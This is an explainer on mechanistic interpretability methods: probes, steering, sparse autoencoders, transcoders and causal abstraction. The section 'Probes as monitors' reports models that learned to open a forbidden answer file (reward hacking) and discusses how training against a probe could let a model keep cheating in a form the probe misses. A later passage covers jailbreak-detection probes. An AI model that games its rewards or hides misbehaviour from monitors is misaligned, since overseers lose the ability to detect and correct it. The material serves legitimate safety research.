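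Jiang found this pattern in small networks trained to track a running state, such as whether a string of digits has contained an odd number of 1s. After Jiang removed a single direction, new probes generally recovered their original accuracy. On two of the tasks, this removal eliminated at most 4.9% of the networks' accuracy, so this test alone might suggest that the networks did not use the property. Repeated projection eliminated 78–98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces of the same size eliminated less than 4%.

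Jiang removed 23 directions from one trained network. A new probe then performed at chance, but the network still solved the task. The network may have stored the property nonlinearly or not needed it at that layer. No linear removal method can distinguish between these possibilities.

### Probes limited to k neurons

A sparse probe has non-zero weights on at most k neurons. Varying k shows how widely a property is spread across neurons. In the plural example, one neuron gives 55% accuracy and two give 100%. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used sparse probes on the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It covered more than 100 properties, with k ranging from 1 to 256.

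Testing every set of k neurons is usually impossible, so the researchers first kept only the neurons whose average activations differed most between the two classes. For small k, they could then find the provably best subset. For larger k, they trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, and repeated this with fewer neurons each time.

Researchers looked for two-word terms such as "social security" in early layers. Many single neurons almost perfectly separated this term from phrases containing only one of its words. But on a wider sample of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three of them separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination observed, because few other phrases activated all three. The number of neurons a probe needs therefore depends on which other phrases it has to distinguish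 the term from.

For these terms, the probe's error fell steadily as k increased and then levelled off. The researchers think the value of k where it levelled off may indicate how many neurons the model really uses. This value is usually higher than the number needed for good accuracy, perhaps because a wider margin between "present" and "absent" makes the signal easier for later layers to use.

In middle layers, a single neuron was often enough to identify a property of a whole passage, such as being in French or containing Go code. Ablating one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest, so a neuron that identifies French very well may still have little effect on the output.

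There is less evidence about late layers, since the main case studies come from early and middle layers. In theory, detecting many phrases in superposition requires large input weights and strongly negative constants. This pattern was much stronger in the first quarter of the layers than in the rest, which suggests that late layers use less superposition of this kind.

A property that needs several neurons isn't necessarily in superposition. A probe for athletes might combine separate neurons for football, baseball and hockey, each with a clear meaning. Larger models represented some properties, such as programming languages and facts about people, with fewer neurons. They could use more neurons for other properties. For example, a large model may replace one neuron for capital letters with separate ones for abbreviations, shouting and constants in code.

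### Steering

Researchers can also add a direction to the activations during a run, which they call steering:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction, often a difference of means, and α sets the strength. If adding a "plural" direction makes a model choose plural verbs, then later layers respond to that direction. This does not show that the model normally uses the direction, because steering, like patching, can activate a pathway that no real input activates.

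Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered Llama-3.1-8B on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They added a direction that distinguishes late from early hours to the activation at "Wednesday", and the predicted departure time moved by one to two hours. The activation also varies along this direction with the hour in sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Wednesday", so steering didn't introduce something wholly unnatural. But the train prompt gives no time before "Wednesday", so the model presumably has no hour to use there in a normal run. To show that the model relies on this direction, researchers would need to remove it from the activations on prompts that do state a time and find that the model's answers get worse.

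### Circles and discrete days

A single direction can't fully represent some properties. If the days of the week lay in order along a line, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends. Spacing them evenly around a circle puts Monday right after Sunday. Projecting the circle onto the line through Monday and the centre loses part of this arrangement, because Tuesday and Sunday get the same value.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found circular representations of days and months in language models. It reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations with days and months, such as finding the day two days after Monday. Researchers have also reported other curved arrangements, including a helix for numbers.

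Fitting a circle through the points for the seven weekdays doesn't show that the positions between them mean anything. According to Gupta and colleagues, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the weekdays and found that steering along it changed the output smoothly, but they steered close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 instead, the output moved in steps, changing little near each weekday and rapidly between them.

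They also tested whether the spaces between days represent time of day, so that Monday evening would lie part of the way towards Tuesday. Clock times moved the activation round the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44–60° apart. Words unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. Steering the activation halfway towards the next day barely changed the predicted hour. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web text, activations clustered at the seven days, and the spaces between them were empty.

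This weakens the claim that the representation is continuous, but it is consistent with the finding that models calculate with the circle, because seven separate points are enough for adding days.

### Words and their roles

A sum of directions can also lose track of which word plays which part. Suppose the digit 2 has the vector (1, 2) and the digit 7 has (3, −1). Adding them gives (4, 1) for both "2, 7" and "7, 2". A tensor product representation, an older idea from cognitive science, instead multiplies each content vector f (the "filler") by a vector r for its position (the "role"):

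h = Σᵢ fᵢrᵢᵀ

With the roles (1, 0) for first and (0, 1) for second, the two sequences become different matrices, here written row by row:

- "2, 7" gives [1, 3; 2, −1]
- "7, 2" gives [3, 1; −1, 2]

Multiplying either matrix by the vector for "first" gives its first column, which is the vector for the first digit. This calculation is linear, so a linear probe can do it.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted this structure, followed by a linear transformation, to activations in real networks. When they replaced the true activation with the fitted one in small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences, the output was still correct 99.97% of the time. They then tested three large language models on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with subject, verb and object as the roles, and the structure explained more than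 60% of the variation in activations at the full stop.

They could also calculate probes from the fitted structure without training each one, and these largely matched the accuracy of trained probes. This suggests that "the subject is an actor" and "the object is an actor" share a representation of "actor", which separately trained probes would not reveal.

In a patching experiment, researchers used the fitted structure to predict how an activation changes when the subject does. The effects of the predicted and real patches were almost perfectly correlated. But each predicted patch started from a real activation and changed only the subject, so the experiment doesn't test the variation that the structure leaves unexplained. The sentences also shared a fixed template, and the researchers chose the roles themselves.

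### Probes as monitors

A probe can serve as a warning system if it reliably signals when a behaviour occurs, even if it doesn't identify the cause. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic already uses probes to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user.

In November 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire said it had also used probes in training. It gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers they were not supposed to open. Ordinary training rewarded success, and the models learned to open the file almost every time. Penalising them whenever a probe detected "reward hacking", or cheating to score well, reduced the rate to nearly zero. The effect carried over to chess problems, where the model trained with the penalty looked at the answers less than 1% of the time, compared with 99% for the model trained without it.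 The models were about 1/300th the size of the largest current systems.

Training against a probe can make it less useful as a monitor. The penalty discourages one pattern of activity, so a model might keep cheating but represent it in a way the probe can't detect. Thomas Fel, one of the researchers, told Booth that recalibrating the probe could allow it to detect the changed pattern. This fits Jiang's finding that a new probe can often read a property after researchers remove the original direction. But recalibration requires new, correctly labelled examples of cheating, which will be harder to collect if the original probe no longer detects them.

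## What do sparse autoencoders add, and where do they fail?

A researcher has to choose a property before training a probe for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations, so it might find properties that nobody thought to test for. The researcher then works out what each direction represents. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels.

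### Rebuilding an activation from two entries

An SAE is a network with one wide hidden layer. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths z, one for each dictionary entry. Its decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the activation:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ, which may be ReLU, sets most of the strengths to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one entry, and the two b terms are constants.

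Suppose a layer has three neurons and the dictionary has four entries:

- A = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- B = (0, 0, 1)
- C = (0.8, −0.6, 0)
- D = (0, −0.6, 0.8)

For simplicity, the encoder in this example uses the same four directions, and all constants are zero. The activation (3, 4, 2) has projections of 5, 2, 0 and −0.8 onto these directions. ReLU turns the −0.8 into 0, and the decoder computes 5A + 2B = (3, 4, 2), which equals the original activation.

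All three neurons are active here, but only two entries are. SAEs therefore fall between the two kinds of explanation. Each entry is a pattern that may be spread over many neurons, as in a distributed representation, but few entries are active on any one input, so researchers can list them and study them one at a time, as they would attention heads. Researchers usually call the entries "features", but an entry is only a candidate for a property that the network represents. Much of the criticism of SAEs concerns whether the entries match such properties.

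### Reconstruction against sparsity

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is λ times the number of active entries. In the example, using both entries gives a loss of 2λ. Leaving out B gives a loss of 4 + λ, because the reconstruction is then off by 2, which adds an error of 2² = 4. If λ is above 4, the loss is lower without B, even if the network uses B.

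A count of active entries gives no useful gradient for training, so many SAEs penalise the sum of the strengths instead. This penalty makes them underestimate the strengths. With λ = 1, the best values for A and B become 4.5 and 1.5 instead of 5 and 2. Newer designs avoid this problem. A JumpReLU SAE sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged, and a TopK SAE keeps only the k largest.

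Sparsity can also distort what an entry means. Suppose a network represents every dog with an "animal" direction plus a "dog" direction. The SAE could use two entries for dogs, but the pressure for sparsity favours a single entry pointing along the sum. The "animal" entry may then be active for cats and horses but not for dogs. Researchers call this feature absorption. Anyone using the "animal" entry as a detector would miss the dogs, although the network represents them as animals.

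### Transcoders

An SAE describes an activation but not the computation that produced it. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on the input to an MLP layer and another on its output. A feature in the first SAE affects features in the second through many neurons at once. Since the neurons are nonlinear, the size of the effect depends on which other input features are active, so no single number describes the connection between two features.

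Researchers introduced transcoders to get around this. A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output:

L = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

Each entry therefore reads one direction from the residual stream and writes another to it. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, entry P writes (0.6, 0.8), and entry Q in a later layer reads (1, 0.5). Ignoring any rescaling by normalisation, each unit of P then adds 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 to Q's input, whatever else is active. Researchers combine connections like this one into attribution graphs for single prompts. The drawback is that a transcoder replaces the MLP and may produce similar outputs by a different calculation.

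### Circuits made of SAE features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAE features as the parts of circuits. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, with 64 times as many entries as the activation had dimensions. They then wrote each activation as

x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Here vᵢ is the direction of entry i, fᵢ is its strength, b is a constant, and ε is the error, which is whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. Including the error makes the equation exact, so the researchers could treat entries and errors as nodes of the network without changing what it computes. They estimated each node's effect with integrated gradients at ten points, kept the nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold, and selected the connections similarly.

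They tested the method on subject–verb agreement. One pair of prompts might be "The teacher" and "The teachers". They measured the output as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". In some prompts, other nouns come between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next word should agree with "athlete".

Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Later work has revisited the comparison with neurons, and Marks and colleagues themselves say it isn't entirely fair, because an error node contains a whole vector, which can carry far more information than one neuron. When they removed the error nodes for the residual stream, the circuits performed much worse. They also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because early entries tend to respond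 to specific words that might not occur in the test prompts.

The smaller circuits were readable. In one for sentences with a relative clause, some entries detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs directly. Others detect the boundary of the clause and help carry the subject's number to its end. But the researchers cut this circuit to 86 nodes so they could label it by hand, and at that size its faithfulness was only 0.21, meaning it covers about a fifth of the model's performance.

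### Removing an unwanted cue

Marks and colleagues also used a feature circuit to change how a classifier generalises. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training set was male and every nurse was female, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender.

The researchers found a circuit of 67 entries for the classifier and read text that activated each one. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, such as those promoting words associated with women, and ablated them. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

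| Classifier | Accuracy on profession (%) | Accuracy on gender (%) | Profession accuracy, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 entries ablated | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 entries ablated, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

After the ablation, the classifier's answers matched gender at close to the 50% rate expected by chance. Once retrained on the original biased data, it performed almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. The researchers couldn't interpret the neurons well enough to choose among them by hand, so they used the balanced data to pick the 55 that mattered most for gender. Ablating these neurons worked much less well, even with the help of the balanced data.

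The task turned out to be easier than it looked. In an online discussion, Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered tokens also did well, and said this lowered his confidence that the method would work on subtler cues. He still thought interpretability had a special advantage when no labelled data separates the unwanted cue from the intended one. Another participant doubted this would happen often, since a developer could spend the same effort collecting better data.

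### SAE probes against ordinary probes

If SAE entries correspond to the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from a few of them might need less data than an ordinary probe and be less easily misled. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 entries whose average strengths differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on them. They compared this probe with five standard methods, including logistic regression, applied directly to the activations.

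When there are many SAEs to choose from, one will sometimes do best by luck. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers used validation data to choose the best method for each task, then measured whether including SAE probes among the options improved results on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes didn't help on average with scarce or unbalanced data either. When the researchers corrupted some of the training labels, a single SAE probe did worse on average than logistic regression.

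SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed in kind from the training data. One entry detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) On French translations, its AUC was only 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The entry represented something narrower than its label, "mentions of living rooms".

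An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline can create such an advantage. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. Taking the maximum of each SAE activation over the whole prompt raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. When the researchers added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

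In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result on a practical task, detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on one set of requests and jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards), then tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 on the new data. A probe using one SAE entry could not fit even the training data well. Probes using about 20 entries fit the training data well but did worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of this gap.

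Smith and colleagues had expected a probe that used a small set of meaningful SAE entries to ignore accidental patterns and therefore transfer better. It did not, and this result, together with other negative ones, led their team to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. However, their comparison slightly favoured the linear probe, because the team had used SAE entries to find accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples and had removed those differences before training either kind of probe.

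Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe, because a label such as "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Smith and colleagues concede that they are now unsure whether it should. But one of the DeepMind researchers replied that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs, since a method that had found the right concepts should at least have come close.

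### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting concepts in text and for steering a model to write about them. For each of four layers in two Gemma-2 models, they sampled 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE entries. A language model wrote examples for each concept. The supervised methods trained on 144 examples per concept, while the basic SAE method used the entry that already had the matching description.

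For steering, another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response rated 0 on any of them scored 0 overall. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
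| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE entry with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Using labelled examples to choose the SAE entry greatly improved detection, so many of the poor scores came from inaccurate descriptions rather than missing directions. But a classifier that only counts words scored about as well. Better detection didn't improve steering either, and the linear probe was also excellent at detection but very poor at steering. So a direction that works for detecting a concept evidently doesn't always work for producing it.

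Wu and colleagues said that better descriptions might help SAEs, and Jørgensen and Hansen tested this in 2026. They labelled SAE entries using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each entry, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and looked for the tag that this share best predicted. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and layer.

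To steer, they set an entry's strength to a chosen value α and restored the SAE's error afterwards, which amounts to

x′ = x + (α − z_f)d_f

where z_f is the entry's original strength and d_f its direction. In the earlier example, raising B from 2 to 6 would turn (3, 4, 2) into (3, 4, 6).

With several of the forums' labels, steering scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen selected entries that matched a tag well, while Wu and colleagues sampled theirs at random, so the two sets of concepts aren't equivalent. Prompting also improved with the new labels, which suggests that they were easier to understand. Still, some entries steer much better than the *AxBench* average implied. Filtering entries first by their effect on the output made little difference. Labels based only on when an entry was active usually predicted what it would make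 the model write about.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Dictionaries have too many entries to label by hand, so researchers often show a language model text that activates an entry and ask it to describe the entry. They score the description by how well a language model can use it to identify other places where the entry is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested what a high score means. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights, then scored 100 entries from each SAE.

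In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models, especially larger ones. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so repeated tokens had different inputs, and the scores fell to about chance.

A random network can produce readable entries because it can preserve structure already in the text. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and only a few elements of z are non-zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so the same few non-zero elements describe the activation, and an SAE may still find them. Nonlinear layers complicate this, but in the researchers' toy experiments random networks seemed to preserve sparse structure or even add to it.

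Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random models, they mostly responded to one token or a few. Because the average scores did not reflect this difference, a high score can't establish that the entries describe something the model learned.

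Synthetic data offers a more direct test, because the researcher knows the true directions. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs recovered these directions almost perfectly if the dictionary was large enough and the sparsity penalty was right. But in a different synthetic setup, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). Success on synthetic data therefore depends heavily on how the researcher constructs it, and for a real language model nobody has a list of true features to check against.

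### Different dictionaries and missing information

Another problem is that SAEs trained on the same model and data learn different features, as Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found. Jørgensen and Hansen cite this finding and warn that a dictionary may not be a complete list. The training objective allows such differences because, if a dictionary has space for only one of two equally common and equally strong features, either choice gives the same loss. The random starting weights may then decide which one the SAE learns. An entry that appears in only one run could still be a real feature, so a feature's absence from a dictionary is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

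The reconstruction error can also contain features that the SAE missed. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, it accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Their circuits performed much worse without the residual-stream errors, so the error can't have been just noise.

To measure the information missing from the SAE's reconstructions on their harmful-request task, Smith and colleagues trained one linear probe on the original activations and another on the reconstructions. The second probe's AUC was 0.0018 lower on test examples like the training data, but 0.048 lower on the new datasets and jailbreaks. So the reconstruction error contained information about harmful intent that mattered more on unfamiliar examples. An SAE with a small average error can therefore still lose information that a safety monitor would need.

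### Repairs and remaining uses

Later training methods address some of these faults. Smith and colleagues say that Matryoshka SAEs, which modify the training loss, seem to have made substantial progress on feature absorption. They also proposed a remedy for entries that are active on a large share of tokens and are often hard to interpret. The usual penalty depends only on the total number of activations, so it treats one entry active on 10% of tokens the same as ten entries active on 1% each. They added a term that grows with the square of each entry's frequency:

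penalty = Σᵢ (pᵢ + pᵢ²/p₀)

Here pᵢ is the share of tokens on which entry i is active, and p₀ sets how frequent an entry must be before the second term dominates. With p₀ = 10%, the single frequent entry incurs a penalty of 0.20, and the ten rare ones incur 0.11 in total. The new penalty largely eliminated very frequent entries but made reconstruction slightly worse. A commenter noted that a frequent entry could be one axis of a real feature with several dimensions, and that splitting it up might improve interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from what the model represents. One of the researchers agreed that this was plausible.

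Newer SAE designs haven't yet clearly improved SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, including Matryoshka SAEs. The newer ones did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The strongest case for SAEs is that they can suggest explanations nobody was looking for. When Smith and colleagues looked for SAE entries that separated harmful from harmless prompts, one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have done well by detecting punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where the AI text was more likely to end with a full stop. They later found that an ordinary probe could also reveal the problem, by running it over a large body of text and checking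 where it responded most strongly.

SAEs also need to be compared with baselines when they are used to audit models. Smith and colleagues consider SAEs promising for investigating unexplained behaviour and cite audits as a possible use. But Marks reports that in an "auditing game", an exercise in investigating a model, semantic search was a good alternative to SAEs. He concludes that learning about a model by studying its training data is easier than expected. SAEs also require a lot of computation before anyone can use them, so finding a real problem doesn't by itself justify that computation.

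In 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen still used SAEs to find and test interpretable directions. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it less useful in products than as a check on labels. An entry that is active on posts about baseball may be responding to some quirk of those posts, but if raising it makes the model write about baseball, the label has support from outside the dataset that suggested it. They propose the same labelling method for image models and for recordings of brain activity.

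## Can a distributed representation be tested as strictly as a circuit?

Raising an SAE entry tests whether it affects the output, but the predicted effect is usually vague, such as more text about baseball. A stricter test requires predicting the network's exact answer after the change. In causal abstraction, researchers derive this prediction from an algorithm that they write down and compare with the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that researchers already know all the low-level causes of a network's behaviour, since they can read every weight and activation. The open question is when a short, readable algorithm is a faithful simplification of those details.

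### Swapping a value in an algorithm

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. It might compute S = a + b and then add c, or compute T = b + c and then add a. Both algorithms always give the same total, so the network's ordinary answers can't show which one it uses.

An interchange intervention can distinguish the two algorithms by giving a variable the value it would have on a different input. Here the base input is (1, 2, 4) and the source input is (5, 3, 1). In the algorithm that starts with a + b, S is 3 on the base and 8 on the source, so running it on the base with S set to 8 gives 8 + 4 = 12. In the algorithm that starts with b + c, T is 4 on the source, so running it on the base with T set to 4 gives 1 + 4 = 5.

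To test the network, the researcher proposes an alignment, a claim about which part of the network represents S. The researcher then patches that part's activation from the source run into the base run and checks whether the output is 12. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs that pass:

IIA = (pairs on which network and algorithm agree after the swap) / (all pairs tested)

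If they agree on 83 of 100 pairs, the IIA is 83%. As Méloux and colleagues explain, a score of 100% for every variable means that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and the algorithm. In practice, researchers can test only a sample of pairs, and a poor sample makes the test too easy. With the source (2, 1, 9), S is 3 on both inputs, so copying a neuron that does nothing would pass. With the source (5, 3, 4), the correct answer after the swap is 12, which is also the source's own total, so copying the entire layer would pass.

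### Distributed alignment search

A network may represent S without having a neuron for it. Suppose the adding network has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.8(a + b) − 0.6c,  h₂ = 0.6(a + b) + 0.8c

Its output is 0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which equals a + b + c. The table shows what happens when a researcher copies different parts of the source activation into the base run. The correct result is 12.

| Copied from the source | Hidden activation | Output |
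|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 5) | 7 |
| First neuron | (5.8, 5) | 8.16 |
| Second neuron | (0, 5.6) | 7.84 |
| Both neurons | (5.8, 5.6) | 9 |
| Projection onto (0.8, 0.6) | (4, 8) | 12 |

A researcher who tried only sets of neurons would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't compute a + b. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such directions. It works as follows:

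1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and save the activations of one layer.
2. Multiply both activations by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates the axes.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the rotated source activation.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its run.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the output that the algorithm predicts more likely, and repeat with other pairs.
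6. Measure the IIA on pairs that were not part of the training.

The training loss is

L(R) = −Σ log p(the algorithm's output after the swap)

where p is the probability that the network gives this output after its own swap. Only R changes during training, and the network's weights stay fixed. In the adding network, DAS can find a direction for a + b. It can't find one for b + c, because the hidden layer has already merged a with b, so the test rules out the other algorithm.

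The researcher has to search by hand for k, the number of coordinates to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this search with a learned mask that sets how many coordinates each variable gets. The remaining coordinates may contain other variables or, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* notes, activity that has no effect on the behaviour.

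Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a small network that receives four objects and answers whether "the first two are equal" has the same truth value as "the last two are equal". DAS found an alignment with 100% IIA between this network and an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately. DAS also reached 100% IIA on a language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another. The two sentences differed in one word, and the proposed variable was whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal".

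The two perfect scores had different explanations. In the language model, Geiger and colleagues could split the supposed entailment variable into a representation of each word, so the subspace held the two words, and later layers could compute the relation from them. In the equality network, they could not split the variables into representations of the individual objects, so that network had computed the relation itself. A perfect IIA therefore shows that a subspace contains enough information to determine a variable, but the network may not have computed that variable yet.

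### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention leaves the rest of the network running normally on the base input, whereas researchers usually judge a circuit by ablating everything outside it. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, applies this stricter standard to claims about what activations represent. The researcher resample-ablates activations, replacing them with their values on other inputs, but the hypothesis restricts which inputs can be used. If an activation is supposed to represent some property, the new input must agree with the original on that property. If the activation is supposed to be irrelevant, any input can be used. If the hypothesis is correct, these replacements should leave the network's performance unchanged.

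Suppose a researcher claims that the first neuron of the adding network represents a + b and nothing else. The researcher can test this on the input (1, 2, 4) by replacing the neuron's activation with its activation on (3, 0, 9), where a + b is also 3. The activation changes from 0 to −3 and the output from 7 to 6.4, so the claim is false. If the researcher instead claims that the direction (0.8, 0.6) represents a + b and the perpendicular direction represents c, the same kind of replacement leaves the output at 7.

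Scrubbing can expose a hypothesis that omits something the network needs. An interchange intervention can miss the omission because the rest of the network still supplies what is missing. But scrubbing doesn't penalise a researcher for claiming too much. If the researcher claims that every activation represents the entire input, the only permitted replacement is the original activation, so the hypothesis passes without explaining anything. Interchange interventions address this by requiring a specific change in the output. A researcher can use the two methods together, and Geiger and colleagues describe both, along with path patching and circuit analysis, as forms of causal abstraction.

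Neither method would have revealed that the supposed entailment variable was a pair of words, because replacing "dog" and "mammal" with another pair in which the first word entails the second leaves the correct answer unchanged.

### Supervised directions against SAE features

One of the variables in the second track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark is the carry digit in addition. The carry is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47, so copying it from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

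For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm finds the position of the correct option and then retrieves its letter. Suppose the correct answer to the base question is D, while the source question labels its options W, X, Y and Z, and the second is correct. Copying the position from the source should change the answer to B, and copying the letter should change it to X. Another task uses a city's country, continent and language, where changing one attribute should not change the other two.

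Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with four alternatives. The simplest copies the whole activation vector. The other three each learn a mask that selects some of the vector's own coordinates, some SAE features, or some principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). The masks and DAS are both trained on the algorithm's predictions, but only DAS uses them to construct its directions. The table gives the average IIA over layers in per cent, with the best layer in brackets.

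| Method | Carry digit, Llama-3.1 | Position of answer, Gemma-2 | Letter of answer, Gemma-2 | Continent, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 54 (65) | 77 (93) | 88 (94) | 75 (83) |
| Selected coordinates | 47 (58) | 63 (84) | 82 (99) | 68 (80) |
| Selected principal components | 37 (56) | 52 (81) | 78 (98) | 62 (74) |
| Selected SAE features | 38 (55) | 51 (65) | 70 (89) | 64 (72) |
| Whole vector | 35 (45) | 44 (77) | 63 (100) | 53 (62) |

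The position column comes from simple questions about the colours of objects, and the letter column from school science questions.

DAS had the best average in almost every comparison, including those not in the table, but its advantage was less consistent at the best layer. For the letter of the answer, copying the whole vector worked perfectly at one layer, presumably because the model had already computed the letter by then. The same method did poorly on average because a vector usually contains several variables, and copying it changes all of them.

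SAE features were generally no better than the vector's own coordinates. Mueller and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but most are dimensions of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. The comparison is therefore evidence against the SAEs, which others had trained without these variables in mind, but it doesn't test whether MLP neurons are readable.

An intervention with no effect would score about 25% on the carry tests, because half of them used random source problems, which should change the answer about half the time, and the other half always required a change. On Gemma-2, no method averaged more than 33%, which Mueller and colleagues consider no better than chance, and they see only faint signs of success on Llama-3.1. The models may not compute a carry digit, or they may represent it in a way that no linear method can find.

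On the benchmark's name task, Mueller and colleagues looked for the position and the identity of the repeated name in the four S-inhibition heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit. They first divided whole heads between the two variables, and the best division assigned three heads to position and one to identity. They then used DAS to find directions within the heads, which reduced the mean squared error in predicting the model's logit difference from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for identity. Dividing up whole heads therefore separates the two signals to some extent, and using directions within the heads separates them better.

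In the 2025 competition based on the benchmark, one team entered two non-linear versions of DAS. The simpler one passed the features through tanh, a function that maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. The other added a small MLP. On Llama-3.1, the simpler version raised the average IIA from 75% to 84% for a city's continent, from 58% to 70% for its country, and from 63% to 72% for its language. The MLP version scored almost the same. Gains on multiple-choice questions were smaller, and on the carry digit the simpler version scored 53%, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS.

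These gains don't show that the models store the attributes non-linearly. Arad and colleagues report that the team used the added MLP only during training, so it may just have helped the search find better directions. They also warn that a flexible method may learn the causal variable rather than find it in the model, and call for more controls.

### The dormant pathway dispute

Even a method restricted to linear directions may find one that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when a researcher patches a single direction. To copy the projection onto a unit vector v from run A into run B, the researcher computes

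patched activation = act_B + (v · act_A − v · act_B)v

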